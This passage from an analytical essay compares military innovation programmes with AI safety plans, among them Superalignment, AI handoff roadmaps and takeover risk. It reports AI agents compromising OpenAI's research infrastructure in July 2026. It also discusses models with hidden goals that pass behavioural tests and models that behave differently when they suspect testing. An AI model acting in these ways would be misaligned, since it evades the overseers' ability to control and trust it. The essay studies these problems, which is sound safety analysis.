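The third step was good because the team could fail it. OpenAI also said that solving the problem included convincing other researchers that it was solved. But the announcement gave no intermediate targets, so after a year outsiders could not tell whether the team was on track.

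The team's best-known result is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), in which Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a model roughly at the level of GPT-2, including its mistakes. With an adjustment that gave more weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, whereas only copying its supervisor would have left it at the small model's level.

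The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, and the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels scores 75%, the training has closed half the gap. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how developers align models in practice. The analogy is also imperfect, because a future model that has read much human writing may be very good at imitating human errors.

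#### Twenty per cent of the computing power

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The promise was generous but vague. The company called the team its main research bet on the problem but expected other teams to contribute, so some of the 20% might have gone to them. The amount was also fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, it would be only 2.5% of the total by mid-2026.

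Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received this allocation, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it.

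Integration has some merit, because safety researchers who work apart from the people training the models may have little influence on them. But it removed the one group whose main job was to meet the four-year goal. Moffett's Bureau of Aeronautics had its own money and could buy arresting gear without asking the battleship admirals. The Superalignment team instead relied on a public promise of chips that it apparently didn't get.

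The team lasted less than a quarter of its planned four years, so its end is much better evidence about OpenAI's commitment than about whether the concept works.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040: Plan A* a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Their deal has four principles:

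- The two countries prohibit the rapid feedback loop in which AI automates AI research.
- Data centres that train frontier models publish what they do, including their alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so no single project gains an overwhelming lead.
- If the deal breaks down, the computing power built under it is destroyed, for example by kill switches in the rival's hands.

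The second principle is the most contentious. Publishing research helps safety researchers everywhere, but it also spreads knowledge of how to train powerful AI with fewer chips. One reader objected that limits on giant data centres would not save anybody if researchers published a method that worked on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for sharing such discoveries. The project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another reader pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing had such a method, each could run it without the other knowing. Secrecy would therefore keep the method from small groups but do little to stabilize the treaty.

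The project also accepts that Plan S, a much longer halt, might be better than Plan A. Supporters of Plan S want to use the extra decades to make people more intelligent before anyone builds superintelligence.

Plan A delays but doesn't avoid the handoff, the point at which people let AI systems take over safety research and the management of further AI development. One contributor wrote that by the end of the scenario people should mostly be handing the remaining problems to AI, but conceded that making AI good enough at philosophy for this could be very difficult and wished the project had thought about it more carefully.

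### Plan C: one company with a short lead

The project's alignment roadmap assumes much worse circumstances, with no international deal and only a responsible company that leads its competitors by one to 12 months. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk, such as slowing down for several months, but they lean towards going ahead.

This is "Plan C" in a scheme that ranks plans by their support from governments and companies. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, where hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the roadmap, recommended putting most effort into Plans C and D. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has to make do with whatever computing power it can get. Fortune's sources described Superalignment as being in roughly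 this position.

The roadmap divides the work into four phases.

| Phase | When it starts | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develop safeguards and tests while AI is too weak to be a major danger by itself |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes the labour of AI research about three times as productive | Guard against AI that may be untrustworthy, and get useful safety research out of it |
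| Pause | AI is capable enough to take over the work, if people could trust it | Stop raising general capabilities and make the AI trustworthy |
| After handoff | People hand over deliberately | AI systems align their successors and deal with the remaining competitors |

#### When to pause

The company pauses once its AI is capable of automating both AI research and the remaining safety work, whether or not it should be trusted to. The roadmap puts the pause this late because more capable AI can do more safety research per month of pause.

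In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that the speed-up AI gives to safety research equals the speed-up it gives to AI research labour raised to the power of 0.6, because safety research is harder to check. A threefold speed-up in AI research would then make safety research about 1.9 times faster (3<sup>0.6</sup>), and a 15-fold speed-up would make it about 5.1 times faster. If the company pauses at the 15-fold point and safety research continues at about five times today's speed, a one-year lead could yield about five years' worth of safety research, and a one-month lead about five months' worth. In practice the company would get less, because the roadmap keeps some of the lead in reserve for after the handoff, and experiments may be limited by chips or by how fast people can understand the results.

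The calculation suggests that the length of the lead matters at least as much as the quality of the plan. The roadmap therefore makes gaining time a priority throughout. For example, it would use AI to develop ways of verifying international agreements, which might bring Plan C closer to Plan A.

The company should stop earlier than the late pause if its safeguards won't hold until then, or if its lead is large enough to allow it. It might continue past that point if the safeguards are clearly holding and more capable AI would speed up the work, though people would probably struggle to follow what such AI was doing.

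#### When to hand over

AI capability triggers the pause, but the handoff also requires trust that the AI systems are aligned and competent enough for each generation to make the next more aligned and competent. Under the roadmap, it would be enough for the AI to follow instructions from the proper authority and not resist correction.

One proposal is to test how AI models behave, including when they do research that is hard to check. A model that knows nothing of events after 2005 could suggest a strategy for AI safety, and people could judge with hindsight whether its ideas were good. A model could also design a rocket without trial launches, and engineers could then build it and see if it flies. The hope is that an AI trained to reason well in such fields will also reason well about alignment.

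A model with hidden goals would have a strong reason to pass the tests, so behavioural tests alone cannot rule out such goals. The company would therefore also study deliberately misaligned models, as Superalignment intended to. But a technique that reveals the hidden goals of those models might miss goals that arise naturally. The roadmap distinguishes a method that fails visibly, after which the company can change its plans, from one that fails while everyone believes it works. Practice bombing on American ranges failed in the second way because it produced accurate results under the wrong conditions.

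#### Other ways out

If alignment looks too hard, the roadmap describes a few alternatives. The company could stop and let its competitors overtake it, spend everything on safety research, and give them the results. This sacrifice would be a credible warning to governments, but according to the roadmap, it is doubtful that any chief executive would agree or that competitors would use the results. The company could also use AI to help scan and simulate human brains, producing people who think at the speed of computers. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort, which makes it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months. Finally, the company could keep the AI under human control and use it to gain enough military advantage to gain more time, which would create obvious new dangers.

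The authors call their roadmap a very rough draft and say its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They still recommend it because, under their assumptions, a company that simply stopped would leave the field to less careful companies. They expect actual companies to do worse than the roadmap, raising capabilities too quickly and never formally deciding to hand over to AI. People would gradually become too slow to follow the work, and AI systems would end up in charge by default.

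This candour is more useful than OpenAI's optimism in 2023 because readers can see which assumptions the plan depends on. The biggest is that a responsible company exists and will use its lead to work on safety when the time comes.

### How much research AI can do

By late 2026, the first half of the concept, that AI could do research at all, looked much stronger than it had in 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and argues that it could also be an automated alignment researcher, which is the same idea as Superalignment with a later target date.

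Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave more detail. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) summarises the main results. Between March and October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers changed which tasks they delegated during this period, so part of the gain may come from better choices of task.

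Success rates vary widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*. Even a 46% success rate is low for long projects. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with that success rate, and any failure ruined it, an agent working alone would finish about 2% of the time. People therefore still intervene often. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

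Google DeepMind also credits AI with speeding up its work. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But the newspaper uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which is much less than AI that does the research by itself.

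The strongest outside evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Rundown AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly 1.3 to 3 for capabilities in general. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though this wasn't a controlled experiment.

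Most of these figures concern tasks with clear goals. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents perform poorly when they must decide what is worth investigating, although its authors aren't sure how much this will hold back automated research. OpenAI's researchers also complained about their agents' judgement. When they sampled the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited those ideas to people. But they said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead. The limits may therefore not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure, so the limits may also become harder to locate.

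Agents are improving fastest at work that is easy to check, but the roadmap's main concern is conceptual research, which is not. If this pattern continues, AI will speed up the building of dangerous systems before it can do the safety research that the handoff plan relies on.

### Whether people can trust it

A high success rate doesn't show that an agent is trustworthy. An excellent human researcher can still steal from the laboratory, and a misaligned agent might do good work for months while waiting for a better opportunity.

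In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions, and suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The company deserves some credit for stopping and for publishing an account of the incident. But in the same post, it reported that these agents were becoming more useful and wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned.

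In August OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its Astra models because of their possible cyber abilities. The following week, the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by 59%, but use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A company following the roadmap would face the same problem on a larger scale during a pause, so it would have to decide in advance how to use the chips. Otherwise researchers will probably use them for other capabilities work.

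Even if AIs doing safety research were honest, their work would need a lot of checking. In October OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematics is relatively easy to check, because a sign error is unambiguous and a proof checker can often find it. No equivalent program can check an argument that a new training method will keep a superintelligent system honest.

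OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share the concern. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he thinks no company has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) adds that he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would give safety research time to catch up, but OpenAI has not said that it will slow down alone.

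Any handoff would need people inside the company who could say that the tests had failed. OpenAI allows some disagreement, since its chief scientist could publicly call for the industry to slow down. But an ordinary researcher is much easier to dismiss than a chief scientist, and might hesitate to discuss doubts about a handoff test with an outside evaluator.

A company with dangerous models needs to control sensitive information, and the AI Futures roadmap depends on keeping a lead, which leaks could destroy. The company would therefore have to decide in advance what its safety researchers may tell outsiders about those tests.

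## What made concept-led programmes work, and how far this applies to AI safety

In most of the nine military and AI programmes, somebody noticed the main weakness early. What happened next varied much more.

| Programme | Problem | Work derived from it | Test that could have overturned it | Who could change course | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Plan Orange | Cross the Pacific and blockade Japan | Landing doctrine, carrier methods | War games and fleet exercises | The Navy's senior officer; Moffett's bureau for aircraft | The Navy changed its route in 1933, then broadly followed the new one |
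| British air defence | Intercept bombers without constant patrols | Radar chain, filter room, fighter control | Interception trials and yearly exercises | Dowding and the Cabinet | Worked by day, failed at first by night |
| German and French armies | Germany: win quickly. France: hold a front with short-service troops | Germany: panzer divisions. France: forts, field telephones | Germany: exercises pushed to failure. France: mostly scripted ones | Each army's high command | Germany won in 1940 and failed in the Soviet Union |
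| Precision bombing | Defeat a country by wrecking its industry | Bomber force, target lists | Exercises against fighters | Air Corps leaders | Heavy losses until escorts arrived |
| AirLand Battle and Assault Breaker | Stop the later waves of a Soviet attack | Radar aircraft, missile, submunitions | Tests of parts, with stationary tanks | Each service, for its own part | Useful parts, no combined weapon |
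| Pentomic Army and Future Combat Systems | Survive nuclear war; reach any country in 96 hours | New divisions; 18 linked systems | Weight calculations, war games | Army chiefs, then the Secretary of Defense | The Army gave up both |
| Safeguarded AI | Put a proven limit on harm from AI | Proof tools, a planned grid controller | Progress of general-purpose AI | Programme director and ARIA's executives | ARIA moved the money and dropped the original theory |
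| Anthropic's thresholds | Keep protections ahead of dangerous abilities | Classifiers, security | Tests of models' abilities | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, weaker promise to pause |
| AI doing safety research | Align AI that people cannot supervise | Weak-to-strong training, deliberately misaligned models | Whether the methods catch planted misalignment | Company leaders | OpenAI dissolved its team; the concept remains untested |

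For the three AI programmes, the last column shows only what happened to the work, because nobody knows yet whether any of them would have kept AI safe.

### Getting a concept adopted

Most theories of military innovation try to explain why armed forces change at all. Barry Posen argues that they rarely change by themselves in peacetime, so civilian leaders who fear a foreign threat have to intervene, often with help from "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas.

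Stephen Rosen disagrees. According to the study notes on his *Winning the Next War*, he thinks civilians can speed up a change already under way inside a service but can seldom start one, because they don't decide which officers get promoted. When President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare for counterinsurgency, the Army formally complied but resisted making real changes. Rosen also thinks mavericks such as Billy Mitchell, who made air power famous, can do harm, because officers without standing in their own service often increase resistance to their ideas.

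The nine programmes mostly support Rosen on where concepts come from. Inskip chose fighters after RAF officers and scientists had shown that interception could work, and Hitler paid for tanks that German officers had been studying for a decade. But it took a Secretary of Defense to cancel Future Combat Systems. Civilians seem better at choosing between concepts and ending them than at thinking of them. This claim is narrower than Posen's, but it could matter for AI, because a government can stop a company from going ahead without a safeguard even if it could never design one itself.

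Sponsors and promotions help explain which ideas a force takes up, but not whether those ideas are good. Rosen's theory is that respected senior officers must back an idea and create careers for those who master it. This fits American naval aviation very well. It also fits a later success described in the study notes, the Army's use of helicopters to carry troops into battle, for which sponsors set up special aviation classes. But Taylor and Shinseki were also respected senior officers with new theories of victory, and in Britain, belief in strategic bombing helped an RAF officer's career whether or not the bombers could find their targets.

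Jensen's *Forging the Sword* attributes changes in US Army doctrine to "incubators", groups with enough freedom from the normal bureaucracy to work out new ideas, and "advocacy networks", which spread them. For AirLand Battle, the incubator was the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC). O'Brien's *The Doctrine of Military Change* (2016) explains that magazines such as *Infantry* and *Armor* then carried the ideas to the officers who would have to use them.

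But TRADOC also produced Active Defense, which lasted only six years. The Air Corps Tactical School was an excellent incubator by Jensen's definition, and its former instructors later wrote the national bombing plan, including the mistake about escorts. The Naval War College had similar freedom but better feedback. Its staff rewrote the rules of their war games as reports came in from the fleet, whereas the Tactical School taught an abstract theory.

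O'Brien asks whether money matters more than structure. AirLand Battle arrived during the Reagan defence build-up, while the Pentomic Army came with a cut of 100,000 soldiers. Money alone doesn't explain much, though, since the German army did its best thinking in the 1920s, when it was poor. O'Brien also argues that incubators would not have saved the French army, because nobody in its high command had clear responsibility for judging new ideas. This is compatible with Gamelin's control over everything officers published, because blocking an article takes much less power than retraining an army around it.

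Andrew Krepinevich studies "disruptive" innovation, a rarer kind that replaces a whole way of fighting, as aircraft carriers replaced the battle line. According to reading notes on his book *The Origins of Victory*, he thinks it requires, among other things, a clearly defined problem, exercises hard enough to expose failure, and leaders who stay in their jobs for a long time. Moffett ran his bureau for 12 years, whereas Yakovac managed Future Combat Systems for two. Even when these conditions are met, preparation usually takes a decade or two.

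Krepinevich's most useful addition is that a force has to change how it measures success, because officers defend measures that make their own branch look good. A navy that judges ships by the weight of shells in a broadside will prefer battleships. *Langley*'s crew instead worked to shorten the time between landings, which determined how many aircraft a carrier could use.

### When a new concept does harm

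Tuck (2023) points out that Posen himself warned against treating innovation as good in itself. The British Army between the wars was more radical about tanks than its reputation suggests, but it relied on them so heavily, with so little infantry and artillery support, that it fought poorly in North Africa in 1941–42.

Tuck takes this example from Kendrick Kuo, whose dissertation, *Military Magic*, proposes a theory of when innovation weakens a force. Kuo argues that the danger comes when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Senior officers then gamble on a radically new capability and cut older ones to pay for it. In war, they discover that the new capability cannot do the job alone and that losing the older ones has left them vulnerable, so their units have to relearn the old methods.

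The Pentomic Army fits Kuo's account closely, and he uses it as a case. Within a few years the Army went back to divisions with battalions, which is the relearning he describes. Future Combat Systems fits less well, since a bigger budget would not have made the vehicles light enough to transport by air. The German army of the 1920s is harder to explain, because it had lost most of its soldiers and had stronger neighbours, yet it innovated successfully. But it treated tanks as an addition to its older way of fighting and kept training its infantry and artillery. Perhaps the worst damage comes from giving up old methods before new ones have been shown to work, whatever the budget.

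Safety teams can face a gap like the one Kuo describes. OpenAI's Superalignment team had four years to solve an unsolved problem, and apparently far fewer chips than it had been promised. Under such pressure, having AI do the research is attractive because the same few people could get much more done, and it may be the right plan. Kuo's theory suggests watching what a company gives up for it, for example whether the company neglects ordinary safeguards because it expects automated researchers to produce better ones soon.

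### Choosing cases by how they ended

Theories of innovation tend to rest on successes. All four of Krepinevich's historical cases are successes, although the historian Richard Overy is unconvinced by some of them. In *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024), he notes that Britain's revolutionary Dreadnought battleships led to an indecisive battle at Jutland, and that Germany's enemies soon copied its use of tanks and aircraft. Rosen looked for mistaken innovations in the American armed forces, reported finding no clear-cut example, and left them out of his study. Plummer, by contrast, mostly picks failures.

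*Delegate to Innovate* (Clare, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should give each important innovation to one accountable leader, with authority that it normally spreads among many officials. The two main cases are Hyman Rickover's nuclear submarines and Bernard Schriever's intercontinental missiles. Both took about five years, compared with an average of 12 for major American weapons today. But successful cases alone can't show that a powerful leader makes success more likely. Even if eight out of ten successful programmes had one, eight out of ten failures might have had one too.

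Clare's list credits William Perry with the F-117A stealth fighter, which was a success. In the same job, Perry also set up Assault Breaker, whose combined weapon nobody built. The stealth fighter belonged to the Air Force alone, while Assault Breaker needed two services to depend on each other, so who owned the result may have mattered more than who led the work.

The nine programmes include failures, but this removes only part of the selection bias, because all nine were big or controversial enough to leave a long record. If a staff officer quietly stops a bad project in its second year, nobody writes an official history of it, although it may be the best example of knowing when to stop. Knowing the outcome also affects how people read the evidence. If Japan had won at Midway, historians might describe the Newport war games as a pastime with unrealistic rules about torpedo bombers.

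The nine programmes are also too few to separate one cause from another, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. The best evidence therefore comes from comparisons in which most other things stayed the same. Britain's defences had the same commanders by day and by night but lacked an adequate sensor at night. The US Army bought both the Stryker and Future Combat Systems after the same 1999 announcement. In 1933 the US Navy changed its plan after losing a war game, while the Air Corps kept its doctrine after Chennault's fighters intercepted the bombers.

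### Warnings that changed nothing

Starting from a specific problem does little to distinguish the successes from the failures among the nine programmes, although military writers often recommend it. Future Combat Systems had a target stated in hours, and the French army knew exactly which enemy it would fight and roughly where, yet both failed. A vague problem probably makes success less likely, since people cannot tell whether they have solved it, but a precise problem can still be the wrong one.

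Tests that could refute the concept look much more important, but the failed programmes had them too. Prételat's map exercise, Chennault's interceptions and the transport engineers' calculations all provided good evidence before the armed forces had to fight with the concepts. The plans stayed the same because changing them would have been so expensive, whereas the Navy could still change its route fairly cheaply in 1933.

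What a test demonstrates also matters. Kent and Thaler (1993), in *A New Concept for Streamlining Up-Front Planning*, distinguish two kinds of demonstration. A technology demonstration shows that a device performs some function under technical conditions. A concept demonstration shows that equipment, procedures and tactics can together accomplish a military task in a realistic setting, and Kent and Thaler want it done before anyone decides to develop and buy the system. The test in which five submunitions hit five stationary tanks was a technology demonstration. The Biggin Hill trials were closer to a concept demonstration, even though the RAF had to make up the radar reports.

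AI safety has many more technology demonstrations than concept demonstrations. Examples of technology demonstrations include training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels and Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks. ARIA planned a concept demonstration on physical systems and then cancelled it. A concept demonstration for a handoff would be a full rehearsal in which AI systems align a successor of limited ability while other AI systems try to sabotage the process. People who know about the sabotage would check whether anyone catches it.

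Protecting dissent is necessary but achieves little on its own. Prételat and Chennault could both say what they thought, and reviewers at the Defense Intelligence Agency even got a written answer about Future Combat Systems, but none of them could delay funding. Dissent seems to work best when spending comes in stages and someone has to defend the next stage against the critics.

*Innovation in the Military* (Scott, Kaahaaina and Stock, 2019) gives the economic reason for such stages. Failure is cheap while a team is experimenting and expensive once procurement begins, so organisations should encourage it early and avoid it later. Rosen similarly advises building several prototypes and delaying large purchases when a technology is uncertain. ARIA's cancelled grant is the clearest example among the nine, because the agency stopped before the expensive stage.

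Britain's radar chain is an exception, since the Air Ministry ordered all of it before most of the first stations worked. By then radar had repeatedly detected aircraft at useful ranges, so the main uncertainty was about engineering. Skipping a stage can be right if the deadline is close and the principle has already been shown to work, but neither was true of Future Combat Systems, which also skipped stages.

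Authority to stop a programme is hard to arrange because it conflicts with the strong leadership that Clare recommends. Clare wants the Secretary of Defense to shield an innovator from what Schriever called "those nit-picking sons of bitches at the Pentagon". That shield could also block valid criticism, such as the engineers' finding that a C-130 could not carry the Army's new vehicles. A sensible compromise is to let the leader decide how to do the work, and let somebody with no stake in the original promise decide whether it goes on to the next stage.

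### Researchers without a commander

Seeckt could order a whole army to study one exercise. AI safety researchers work for rival companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes, and nobody can direct them all. This protects the field from a single closed concept, because a researcher who thinks one group's theory is wrong can work on another, but it also makes the results much harder to combine. Assault Breaker is the nearest military parallel, since each service was willing to pay for its own part and nobody could make them pay for the whole. Responsibility for a safety plan that needs secure data centres, reliable monitoring and an international agreement is split among even more parties.

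Many researchers also depend on the companies they may need to restrain. They need access to the strongest models, and often a salary and chips as well. The Royal Navy similarly depended on the RAF for its aircraft between the wars, and the RAF had other spending priorities. Clare warns that a named leader also needs authority and resources. Superalignment had two eminent leaders and a public promise of chips, but others in the company controlled their allocation.

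Scott and colleagues pass on advice from Terry Pierce, a retired naval officer, to disguise a disruptive idea as an improvement to the existing way of fighting. Carriers began as scouts for the battleships, so battleship admirals had less reason to oppose them. Safety researchers can similarly present a monitor as a way to make a product more reliable. This works for safeguards customers would want anyway, but not for a pause, which can't be presented as a product feature. A disguised concept is also hard to test openly.

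The most serious difference is that militaries usually have time to learn from a failure. Tuck describes most wars as races to correct the mistaken assumptions that both sides started with. The Marines revised their methods after Tarawa, and the Eighth Air Force had months to find a long-range escort after Schweinfurt. Even then, according to the study notes, Rosen concluded that General Arnold "got lucky", because a change in how the Germans deployed their fighters helped make the escorts effective. If a misaligned AI system takes control of its developer's computers and then of much else, there may be no time to learn from the failure.

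Some AI failures do allow a second attempt, however. After OpenAI's agents compromised its research systems in July 2026, the company was able to shut part of them down and tighten its restrictions. Developers can learn from such failures, as armed forces do, and can also repeat a test thousands of times on the actual system, whereas a navy cannot repeat a war. The lack of a second attempt is a problem mainly for plans that depend on one irreversible step, such as a handoff.

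A safeguard that holds against a model too weak to defeat it may not hold against a stronger one. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* similarly warns that American forces may be too confident in innovations that have worked only in small wars.

### Poor forecasts and models that suspect a test

Military experience might make people too sceptical about how fast AI will improve. The US Navy, for example, spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic rail gun that officials had called revolutionary, and cancelled it in 2021. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* cites Amara's Law, the idea that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

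But AI can also improve faster than people expect. Dalrymple planned a large grant around abilities that general-purpose models then began to acquire without it. When FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, launched in November 2024, models solved under 2% of its problems. The next month, OpenAI reported that a new model had solved about a quarter of them.

Because of surprises like these, a concept-led team may find that its premise no longer holds, and a capability-responsive team may get less warning than it planned for. Amara's Law could still apply to safety methods, so the early arrival of the models is no reason to assume that a new safety method will also arrive early.

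Realistic trials are difficult too, because some models say they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. Planners scripted the French exercises, but in an AI trial the model itself might make the test less realistic by behaving differently when it suspects one.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave equally well when it suspects nothing, but a laboratory can only check this with tests the model does not suspect. Suppose the laboratory runs 1,000 tests and the model suspects 960 of them. If the model would misbehave in 1% of cases where it suspects nothing, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in the other 40 tests is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 67%. If the model suspected none of the 1,000 tests, the laboratory would almost certainly see some misbehaviour.

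The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes auditing before release as one part of oversight, along with monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. If audits become less informative, developers will have to rely more on monitoring and investigations, which reveal problems later and so leave less time to respond.

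### When to start: an illustration with invented numbers

Whether to start early depends largely on how long a defence takes to build, how much warning there will be, and how likely the plan's premise is to be true. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a team has 30 months before the first clear sign of a danger, and building a defence from nothing takes 30 months. The danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the 40 months after the sign, so if the team still needs *b* months of work when the sign appears, it finishes in time with probability 1 − *b*/40. It can spend the first 30 months in one of three ways.

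- **Concept-led.** The team builds the defence that its plan calls for. If the premise is true, the defence is ready before the sign appears. If it is false, the team starts again and needs the full 30 months, which gives it a 25% chance.
- **Capability-responsive.** The team works on tests and tools that would help with any defence. These cut the later building time to 18 months, so its chance is 55% whatever the premise.
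- **Mixed.** Half the effort goes to each. The first general tools help the most, so half the effort still cuts a new defence to 20 months, or a 50% chance. If the premise is true, the team has half the planned defence left to build. That would normally take 15 months, but the tools reduce it to ten, for a 75% chance.

If *p* is the probability that the premise is true, the chances of success are 0.25 + 0.75*p* for the concept-led team, 0.55 for the capability-responsive team, and 0.5 + 0.25*p* for the mixed team.

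| Probability that the premise is true | Concept-led | Capability-responsive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% | **55%** | 52.5% |
| 30% | 47.5% | 55% | **57.5%** |
| 50% | **62.5%** | 55% | **62.5%** |
| 70% | **77.5%** | 55% | 67.5% |

Concept-led work beats waiting once the premise is more than 40% likely, and the mixed portfolio is the best of the three between 20% and 50%. Many real plans probably fall in that range because they depend on several premises. AWPD-1 had four, and if each had been 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four were true would have been 41%.

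The results change a lot if warning is short. If it lasts between 0 and 20 months, the capability-responsive team succeeds only 10% of the time. The concept-led team succeeds exactly when its premise is true, so even a plan with a 15% chance of being right is better than waiting. The mixed team does worse than the concept-led one at every value of *p*, because half a defence is often not ready in time. If warning can last as long as ten years, the choice hardly matters. When the premise has a 70% chance of being true, the concept-led team succeeds 92.5% of the time and the capability-responsive team 85%.

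The ability to abandon a plan also has measurable value. If warnings are again up to 40 months, but contracts and public promises stop the concept-led team from restarting, its chance of success falls to *p*. To beat the mixed portfolio, its premise must then be more than 67% likely to be true, instead of more than 50%. An organisation that finds it hard to admit mistakes should therefore commit to fewer early plans.

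The illustration treats the premise and the warning time as independent, but unexpectedly fast AI progress can make a premise false and shorten the warning at the same time. This would hurt all three teams. It would hurt the concept-led team most if its plan assumed slow progress, because that team would have to start again with very little time.

Lead times vary widely. Kent and Thaler put the average time from a military concept to a working capability at 10 to 15 years. Anthropic took 20 months from its first scaling policy to activating ASL-3 protections, and some of the classifier work took less time. Security against state-backed thieves could take years, and a treaty with working inspections might take longer. Waiting for clear evidence of danger before starting on defences this slow would probably mean not having them when they are needed.
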